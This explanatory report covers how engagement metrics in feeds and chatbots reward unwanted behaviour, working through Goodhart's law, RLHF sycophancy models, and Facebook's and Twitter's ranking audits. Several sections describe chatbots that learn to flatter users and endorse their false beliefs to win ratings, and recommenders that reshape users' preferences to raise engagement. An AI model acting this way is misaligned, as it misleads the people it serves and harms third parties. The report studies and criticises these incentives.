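# When AI products win engagement through behavior their designers did not want

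## What it means to meet an engagement objective in an unwanted way

An engagement objective is the goal of raising some measure of user activity, such as clicks, replies, shares, time spent, thumbs-up ratings or return visits. A company may announce the goal or just build it into how it trains and tests a product. Most large social media feeds work this way, and so do some chatbots. Sometimes a product reaches the goal in a way its designers did not want. For example, a feed may fill up with posts that make people angry, a chatbot may flatter its users, or a bot on a public network may attract an audience by being offensive. Establishing whether the goal caused the behavior in a given case is harder than it looks, and the answer depends partly on what the company counts and how the count affects the product.

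### Engagement as a stand-in for value

People in the industry use "engagement" in a narrow sense and a wide one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop for platform staff and academics, uses the word only for actions on a single item, such as a click, a comment or time spent watching. It uses "retention" for the choice to come back to the product, which companies count as daily or monthly active users. Chatbot makers count similar things, such as whether someone who opened the app today opens it again tomorrow. From here on, this report uses "engagement" in the wide sense, which includes all of these, because any of them can serve as the goal.

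Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define engagement as behavior in the normal course of using a product that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A company might want to know whether its product leaves people better informed or less lonely. It cannot observe that directly, so it uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what it cares about. Behavior is a convenient proxy because users produce it just by using the product. Stray and colleagues say that surveys and paid raters yield many orders of magnitude less data.

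Platforms also have a commercial reason to rank by predicted engagement, because it keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months, according to evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

*SAGE* (2026) explains why the developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, optimize it for next-day retention instead of scores on a clinical depression questionnaire. Their software logs retention automatically, while questionnaires burden patients, and many stop filling them in. Earlier research on Ash also found that people who used it more improved more, and a chatbot that nobody returns to cannot help anyone. These reasons are respectable, but they hold only as long as people come back because the product is helping them.

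People often engage with content for reasons other than valuing it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that someone may reply to a post because it made them angry, or keep watching videos out of temptation. Researchers describe this gap with two terms from economics, revealed preferences (what people's behavior suggests they want) and stated preferences (what people say they want when asked). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that ranking a feed by engagement relies on revealed preferences, so a click counts as a wish to see the item. The general tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people use it as a target is called Goodhart's law.

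### How the measure gets into a product

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. It usually works in stages. It gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, gives each one a score, and then adjusts the order, for example to avoid ten posts in a row on one topic. The score does most of the work. On X, formerly Twitter, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each candidate, and the software adds the predictions up with weights:

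score = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a repost × chance of a repost) + …

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights from the code that the company released in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a pleasant photograph has a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like. On those three terms it scores 0.42. An insulting post with a 6% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 5% of a like scores about 0.86, roughly double, because the reply term counts a furious answer and a friendly one alike. X has since cut the weight of a reply to 5.0, in figures it published in August 2026. With the other two weights unchanged, the insult would still win, by about 0.35 to 0.25. (These percentages are invented, and the real formula has more terms, including one for negative feedback.)

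OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually trains the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

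When the reward signal comes from people's ratings or choices, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a version aimed squarely at engagement, which Meta used for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta then trained a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

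−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, given the conversation so far, and σ converts the gap between two replies' scores into a predicted probability that the annotator chose one over the other. If the scores are equal, each reply has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88% chance. The chatbot then trains against these scores, which can cover far more conversations than annotators could read.

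A system prompt is a set of standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. It can set the chatbot's name and tone and list forbidden topics. Editing the prompt doesn't change the model's trained parameters, so an operator can change the chatbot's behavior within hours.

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Companies use the result to decide which version everyone gets. Meta's tests of its chatbots typically send 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one for a week. For each test, Nie and colleagues report breadth, which is roughly the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and depth, which is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Of eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024, seven improved on the previous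 version, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

### Four channels from the goal to the behavior

Engagement pressure can therefore reach a product's behavior at several points. The examples below are invented.

| Channel | How the pressure acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The reward signal favors whatever earned engagement before | A chatbot learns to praise every poem because praise drew thumbs-up ratings |
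| Selection between versions | The company keeps the version with the better numbers | Of two tutoring apps, the one that makes students feel clever wins the A/B test and ships |
| Instructions | Staff write the goal, or a tactic that serves it, into the system prompt | A prompt tells a companion character to sound hurt when the user says goodnight |
| Audience | Users provoke the behavior and pass it around | People repost a bot's replies only when it is rude, so they keep baiting it |

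The channels often combine. *SAGE* describes a cycle for Ash in which selection acts on instructions. The developers generate new system prompts from real conversations, test them on users and keep the one with the best next-day retention. They first discard any prompt that does worse on their checks for safety and for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests.

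It matters which channel was responsible, partly because the remedies differ. A developer can rewrite a bad instruction in an evening, which is why OpenAI edited the system prompt first when its April 2025 update to GPT-4o proved too flattering, then restored the older model. Selection is also easy to overlook, because a developer can truthfully say it never trained a model on engagement data even if it repeatedly picked whichever version people used more.

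### Three tests for every case

A case counts as a clear instance of the problem when the evidence answers yes to three questions:

1. Was there an engagement objective?
2. Did the behavior raise the measure?
3. Did the designers really not want the behavior?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a company can "maximize" a measure. The measure may be a goal for the whole firm. It may be a team's target over six to twelve months, checked against users who never received the team's changes. It may be used to decide whether a feature launches after a test of a week or two, or it may be part of the ranking formula. Companies' denials about the objective therefore need careful reading, because an executive can truthfully deny one of these uses while the company relies on another.

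Meta's objective is clear because Nie and colleagues say they optimized for engagement. OpenAI's is less clear. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to a useful product. Return visits are still a measure of engagement, though they give less direct encouragement to prolong a conversation. X's objective is harder to determine from outside the company. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the ranking code that X released in 2025 and found 30 weights, all set to zero by default, with the real values omitted. Outsiders could see which kinds of engagement the system predicted but could not tell from the release which ones it rewarded.

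A randomized comparison is the best way to determine whether the behavior caused the measure to rise, but much of the evidence is weaker. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both talked longer and drawn more such messages. A correlation is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

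At Meta, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery also cluster. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore learned to favor flattery, even though the flattery may not have caused any of those ratings. An engagement objective could thus produce flattery even if flattery did nothing to increase engagement.

It also matters which measure rose, and over what period. In Meta's twelfth version, the reward model, which stood in for engagement, scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. That was well above the usual range, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. According to records that Cunningham and colleagues cite, these users' activity was higher after a month but lower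 after two years, a decline that a test of a week or two would miss.

The third question is about what the designers want, which can differ from what users want. A company may be content with a feed that its users say they dislike. "Unwanted" also covers three different situations.

- Nobody foresaw the behavior. The staff chose a reasonable proxy and learned what it rewarded from the results.
- Staff warned about the behavior, or about something close to it, and the company launched anyway. The warning may have been vague. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers said only that the model felt slightly off.
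- Management invited the behavior, or a milder form of it, and got more than it would defend in public. Elon Musk's request for "divisive facts" to train Grok, the chatbot built into X, is an invitation of this kind.

The word "unwanted" fits less well further down that list. In the last situation, people at the company may object only to the degree of the behavior, or only some of them may object to it, since engineers, policy staff and owners can want different things. What a company says after a scandal is poor evidence of what it wanted beforehand. Better evidence is a written rule that predates the behavior, or a record of the company accepting lower engagement to remove the behavior.

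What a company already knows also limits which results it can later call unforeseen. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". From then on, Facebook had reason to expect borderline posts to do well in a feed ranked by engagement.

### Malfunction and misuse

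Much bad behavior is unrelated to engagement. Meta's chatbots sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. On a deliberately hard set of test prompts, they also failed to answer Hindi speakers in Hindi 75% of the time before the team fixed the problem. These are ordinary malfunctions, and there is no sign that they kept anyone chatting.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a chatbot does something because it wins engagement. Meta's models used more emoji as they were trained, which might look like a typical trick for holding attention. The team then stripped all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that using them could not earn a reward. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

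Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. When someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to write malware, the user gets what they wanted and the product gains nothing. Companies have put much of their effort into preventing misuse. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety checks able to block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Those checks had little relevance to a model that flattered ordinary people who meant no harm. With public bots, misuse can also increase engagement. If a user goads a bot into a slur and the screenshots bring in thousands of visitors, the case belongs under the audience channel.

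## Theory: why an engagement measure can reward what nobody wanted

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, in a random sample of posts, people may well engage with the ones they value. But when software searches thousands of posts for the most engaging, it also finds posts that get engagement for other reasons.

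Part of the trouble is plain noise. Suppose a post's engagement equals its value to the reader plus something unrelated, such as how provocative the headline is, and both parts follow a bell curve with the same spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

expected gain in value = gain in engagement × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise)

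With equal spreads, the fraction is one half. A post that scores 2 points above average on engagement is worth 1 point more than average to the reader, and a post that scores 4 points above is worth 2 points more. Selecting for higher engagement still helps the reader, but the gap between engagement and value to the reader grows from 1 point to 2. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional form of the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone.

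Noise of this kind never makes the reader worse off. Selection can do that only if the part of the measure unrelated to value produces rare but enormous values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. In one of its calculations, the value of an item has an upper limit, while the discrepancy between measure and value follows a power law, which makes extreme discrepancies far more common than a bell curve would. The measure's overall correlation with value is above 0.9999. Selecting items with higher and higher scores helps at first, then hurts, and eventually the chosen items are no better than a random pick, because only an extreme discrepancy can produce a score that high.

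From this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation is 0.9, choosing anything narrower than about the top half can backfire. Choosing the top 1% safely, as when a feed picks ten posts out of a thousand, would require a correlation of at least 0.99995. Whether the limit applies to real feeds depends on how the discrepancy is distributed, which is hard to check when nobody can observe the true value. They suspect that feedback between a product and its users produces the dangerous kind of distribution, but call that part of their argument speculative.

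Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimized a chatbot against an imitation and checked the results with the original. The imitation's score kept climbing while the original's rose and then fell. When the method was to generate many replies and keep the top-scoring one, the original's score followed

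score = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the imitation. The score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. More comparison data gave better results and less of this effect. The experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and the ratings it imitates, since a machine supplied the "true" score. In a real product there is a further gap between what people rate highly and what is good for them.

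### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a reason for that further gap. They compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping someone would move it.

In the model, a user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, the user's reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

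| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| v̄ | Average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested | 3 |
| W | Value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more | 0.8 |
| p | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness" | varies |

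A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, here five, and each brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase the user would rather leave but cannot until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the user gets nothing from the item and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases gives the expected length of a session, T, and the user's expected welfare, S:

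T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) adds to T and subtracts from S. Each extra item due to moreishness lengthens the session by one item and leaves the user worse off by W.

| Moreishness p | Items per session T | User's welfare S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

At p ≈ 0.91 the user's welfare reaches zero, and beyond that the reflective self stops opening the app. A company that tuned its content for longer sessions would see steady growth and then a sudden loss of users, with no earlier warning in its session data. If the company had instead left p at zero and made the content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.89, sessions would also have grown to nine items, but the user's welfare would have been 18 instead of 6.

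Sessions can also lengthen at the user's expense without an impulsive self, when content takes longer to satisfy people and gives them less value per item. For example, someone might sit through a series of instructional videos because nobody made a short one. With p at zero, q at 0.9 and v̄ at 1.5, the session doubles to ten items and welfare halves to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must be either more moreish, or both slower to satisfy and less valuable per item.

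A company should not necessarily remove everything moreish, because such content is often more enjoyable too. If v̄ increases with p, so that v̄ = 3 + p, the user does best at p ≈ 0.55, with sessions of about six items. The longest sessions, of nearly 20 items, still leave the user with no net benefit.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out profit, so the harm comes entirely from treating what users do as what they want. A company can therefore produce a result it did not want without being greedy or careless in choosing its goal. The model is less realistic about users, who predict accurately how long a visit will last and quit once visits stop being worthwhile. Someone who underestimated the length of their visits would keep opening an app that left them worse off.

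### How thumbs-up ratings can pick the worse chatbot

Ratings can mislead in the same way as time spent, even though they look more like considered judgments. Suppose an A/B test compares two versions of a chatbot over 100 conversations each. When the user is right, both versions answer correctly and are equally popular. When the user is wrong, version A corrects the mistake and version B agrees with it.

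| | Conversations | Thumbs-up for A | Thumbs-up for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 80 | 60% | 60% |
| User is wrong | 20 | 30% | 70% |
| Overall | 100 | 54% | 62% |

The overall figures are 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 for A and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 for B. B wins the test without anyone asking for flattery at any stage, and its entire lead comes from the 20 conversations in which it endorsed something false. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that failures of this type rarely look like a general collapse, and B does work well in four out of five conversations.

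Now let the company add a primary reward for accuracy. A is right every time and gets 1.0, while B gets 0.8. If the primary reward has weight w and the thumbs-up rate has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are

A: 1.0w + 0.54(1 − w)

B: 0.8w + 0.62(1 − w)

A scores higher than B when 0.2w is greater than 0.08(1 − w), or when w exceeds 0.08/0.28, about 0.29. Below that, the company ships B even though it measures accuracy and includes it in the score.

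In this example, the threshold for w would stay the same if users were wrong less often. If they were wrong in only 5 conversations out of 100, B's lead in ratings would shrink to 0.02 and A's lead in accuracy would shrink to 0.05, so the threshold would still be 0.29. The threshold does depend on the quality of the accuracy check. At the original rate of user error, if the check caught only half of B's false answers, B would score 0.9 on accuracy and w would have to exceed 0.44.

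Selection between finished versions is only one of the channels. For training, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In their idealized version of the method, training reweights each possible reply according to its reward. If all agreeing replies earn one score and all corrections another, the rule becomes

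new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where β stands for how hard the developer optimizes. Take a model that agrees with mistaken users half the time, and a reward that favors agreement by 0.4. With β at 1, the model ends up agreeing about 60% of the time, and with β at 5, about 88%. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, the same training would barely change it, because it amplifies a tendency that is already there.

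Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy on those questions rose with the number of replies generated. On the other questions, it fell. Optimization therefore does not inherently increase sycophancy, and on most questions these reward models favored truthful replies.

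The reason raters would favor agreement is less certain. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

### Harm to people who give no rating

A thumbs-up records, at best, what a reply did for the person who rated it. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and the chatbot calls the sister selfish. The user feels better and rates the reply highly. If the quarrel then gets worse, the sister suffers too, but she can't rate the reply. Collecting more ratings from users would not help, because they would still not measure how the reply affected her.

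*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). They treat what people value as a set of attributes and find conditions under which optimizing any proxy that leaves out one attribute ends in catastrophe. The intuition is that resources are limited, so an optimizer increases the attributes in the proxy by taking resources from the omitted one. These conditions matter because an omitted attribute is safe if it does not compete with the others.

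On a feed, the third party may be another user. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site where people clicked on articles and could then highlight them, similar to a "like". A click raised an article's popularity by 1, and a highlighted click raised it by 1 + η. With η at 100, one highlighted click outweighs a hundred silent clicks. People with more extreme views highlighted more, so the articles they read rose in the rankings, and less extreme users then saw and clicked on those articles more often.

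Their main experiment with human participants introduced the highlight bonus and personalized rankings together, so only their simulations separate the effects of the two. They also measured what people read, which may not change what people believe.

### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

The potato-chip model assumes that the reflective self's wishes stay the same, but a product that someone uses every day may change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. A recommender system that optimizes long-term engagement can therefore increase it by shifting users toward those tastes. Standard engagement measures don't penalize this shift, so a system could completely overwrite a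 user's preferences and still score very well if the user kept clicking.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed a whole group of users toward one narrow set of preferences. A recommender that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, used to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. The simulated users' preferences changed according to an assumed rule. The simulations show that the incentive to manipulate preferences exists, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice.

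*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one he is shown earns the system −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns +100, and the total after three is +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions, each based on what he wants at the time, will convert him against his original wishes if it plans at least three steps ahead.

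Making the system shortsighted does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait raises engagement at once and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead always chooses it. Facebook's two-year test fits this pattern, since weaker quality controls raised activity at first and lowered it later. Scoring everything by users' initial preferences has a different drawback. A therapy chatbot optimized for what a patient approved of on the first day would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient might otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that its best action is often to do nothing.

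Some researchers class ordinary RLHF with objectives that score an interaction by how the person feels at the end. A chatbot can then earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Other researchers have since tested this incentive by training models on simulated users.

Testing a product before launch may not reveal the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose developers underestimated how strongly past content would influence users' tastes. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored each one under both the developers' assumption and the true strength of that influence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm that scored highest under the developers' assumption had a true satisfaction score of only 986, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539.

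Asking people what they want, the usual remedy, also works less well when their preferences change. The guest who ate too many chips will say so in a survey, but once Bob's preferences have changed, he will report that he is getting what he wants.

### Are revealed preferences the real ones?

Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. A defender of engagement ranking can reject that assumption and argue that perhaps users want what they choose. Someone who claims to want documentaries but watches celebrity gossip may be describing the person they would like to be. Their viewing may be better evidence of what they want than a survey answer, because they gave up their time for it. On this view, a company that overrides the choice is being paternalistic, restricting people for their own supposed good, and its staff's tastes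 are likely to decide what counts as good.

The same difficulty arises in work on changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order her some. If the assistant refuses, it puts her earlier wishes above her current ones. The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. If Bob's conspiracy theories are replaced with piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, the same numbers describe a good teacher. Even evidence that a feed favors emotional posts is compatible with the reply, because Milli and colleagues concede that users might have picked those posts themselves if they had finer controls.

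This reply is fairly persuasive for entertainment and for users who knowingly want comfort. It is weaker when users lack information. The mistaken users who gave version B its 70% did not know that its answers were false, so their ratings don't show a preference for being misled. The reply also doesn't apply to the sister in the quarrel, because her interests don't depend on what the user prefers.

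The two views predict different behavior when people choose in advance, informed and away from temptation. To test this, a company could let people try two versions of a product for a few weeks each, tell them what each version does and how long they spent on it, and ask them to pick one for the following month. If engagement reveals what people want, most should pick the version they used more and be content to keep it. If impulse drives engagement, many should pick the version they used less, or set themselves limits. For the two chatbots, an equivalent test would be to mark the false answers and ask the same users to rate the conversations again.

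Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several signs that are easier to check. A company can ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they do spend. In the worked example with p at 0.8, users want five items and look at nine. The company can also check whether sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, whether users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, and whether more of them turn on break reminders as the company optimizes harder. Each of these patterns would count against the view that people simply want what they click on, but none is decisive alone, because visits can also fall when a competitor launches something better. Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users about which individual tweets they wanted to see.

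If the product may have changed its users' preferences, the company also has to ask similar people who have not used it to make the same choice, ideally people chosen at random not to receive it. If those people, fully informed, reject the version that regular users endorse, the company would know that the product had changed what people want, but it would still have to decide whose preferences should count.

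## Audits and field experiments on recommender systems

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the stream of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would favor posts that got friends and family talking, and that publishers' posts would become less prominent. He said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, because it did not regard those comments as meaningful. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result of the changes.

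Facebook also had a less publicized reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from leaked documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN Business, dates the plan to December 2017. The change was therefore meant to increase engagement, though of an unusual kind, since Facebook gave up some viewing time to get more comments and reshares.

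Under the new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as substantial, the comments would have earned 480,000 points before multipliers, as many as 480,000 likes. Like X's weight for replies, the points did not depend on tone.

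BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that fall that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that giving reshares so much weight amplified angry voices, since misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

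Some of these sources had a stake in the issue. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is a political party's estimate of its own conduct. The data scientists had no such stake, and many users they surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. This evidence doesn't establish how much angrier the feed became overall.

In internal tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But these tests measured the effect of all parts of the change together, including showing people more posts from close friends, so they can't show that anger produced the gain.

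### The angry button

The emoji reactions are a cleaner test because Facebook later changed their weights separately. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces their history through the leaked documents. From 2017, every reaction, including "angry", counted as much as five likes. A staff member warned at the time that favoring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although a click would make Facebook show more posts of that kind.

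In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions in its feed ranking to four times that of a like. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed several times that year to weight anger below the other emotions, but the company did not adopt the change worldwide. In 2020 it cut all the reactions to 1.5 times a like, and that September it set "angry" to zero.

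After that last change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their level of activity stayed the same. The weight on anger therefore fails the second of the three tests, because it had spread material that Facebook did not want, with no sign that it raised overall activity.

The company may have lost so little because angry reactions contributed few points. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points and love reactions 55 billion, while likes, at one point each, added 63 billion. An infuriating post probably got far more points from the comments and reshares it provoked.

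Facebook was slower to give up those parts of the formula. One component, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced this component for political and health posts, and the company made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

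Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded publicly in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He accused the newspaper of cherry-picking from leaked material and said it was plainly false that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that a company may reject a researcher's idea because the tradeoffs are worse than the problem. He did not dispute the point values or the findings about reshares. A spokesman, Andy Stone, added that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to the charge that the ranking change caused political division, but Facebook staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the change rewarded angry posts.

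Whether the behavior was unwanted at Facebook depends on the date. Facebook was already demoting engagement bait before the launch and promised to continue, which is good evidence that in January 2018 it did not want posts that provoked people just to get comments. By April 2020 its leaders had been warned for two years, and Zuckerberg made any broader fix conditional on how much it would reduce MSI.

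### What Twitter's ranking selected

Outside researchers can record what a feed shows, though they can't rerun Facebook's internal analyses. Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in a single random order, without being told which feed each came from.

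The comparison holds constant the user, the accounts they follow and the day's events. It therefore avoids a weakness in earlier studies, which found that angry tweets got more engagement but could not rule out that users had chosen to follow angry people.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet 0.47 SD above the chronological average would rate higher than about 68% of chronological tweets.

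| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
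| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues preregistered their predictions, and one was wrong. They expected the engagement feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests whether its rankings bring users back and that people return to what makes them feel good. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, including happiness and anger. The ranking seems to favor strong feelings in general, and anger much more than the others.

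The last two rows bear on the dispute over revealed and stated preferences. Users in the audit liked the engagement ranking's selection of tweets a little better than the chronological one, which weakly supports the view that people want what they engage with. But they liked its selection of political tweets less than the chronological one, and anger rose most for political tweets. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the company's measure went up while users got political tweets they wanted less.

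The audit does not establish that anger caused the extra time. Twitter's ranking also added popular tweets from accounts the user did not follow, and those might have held people's attention for other reasons. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also rated every tweet, whereas someone scrolling would skip most of them. The audit probably underestimates the ranking's effects, because users choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking has shown them, so some of its influence is already present in the chronological feed.

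### A feed built from what people say they want

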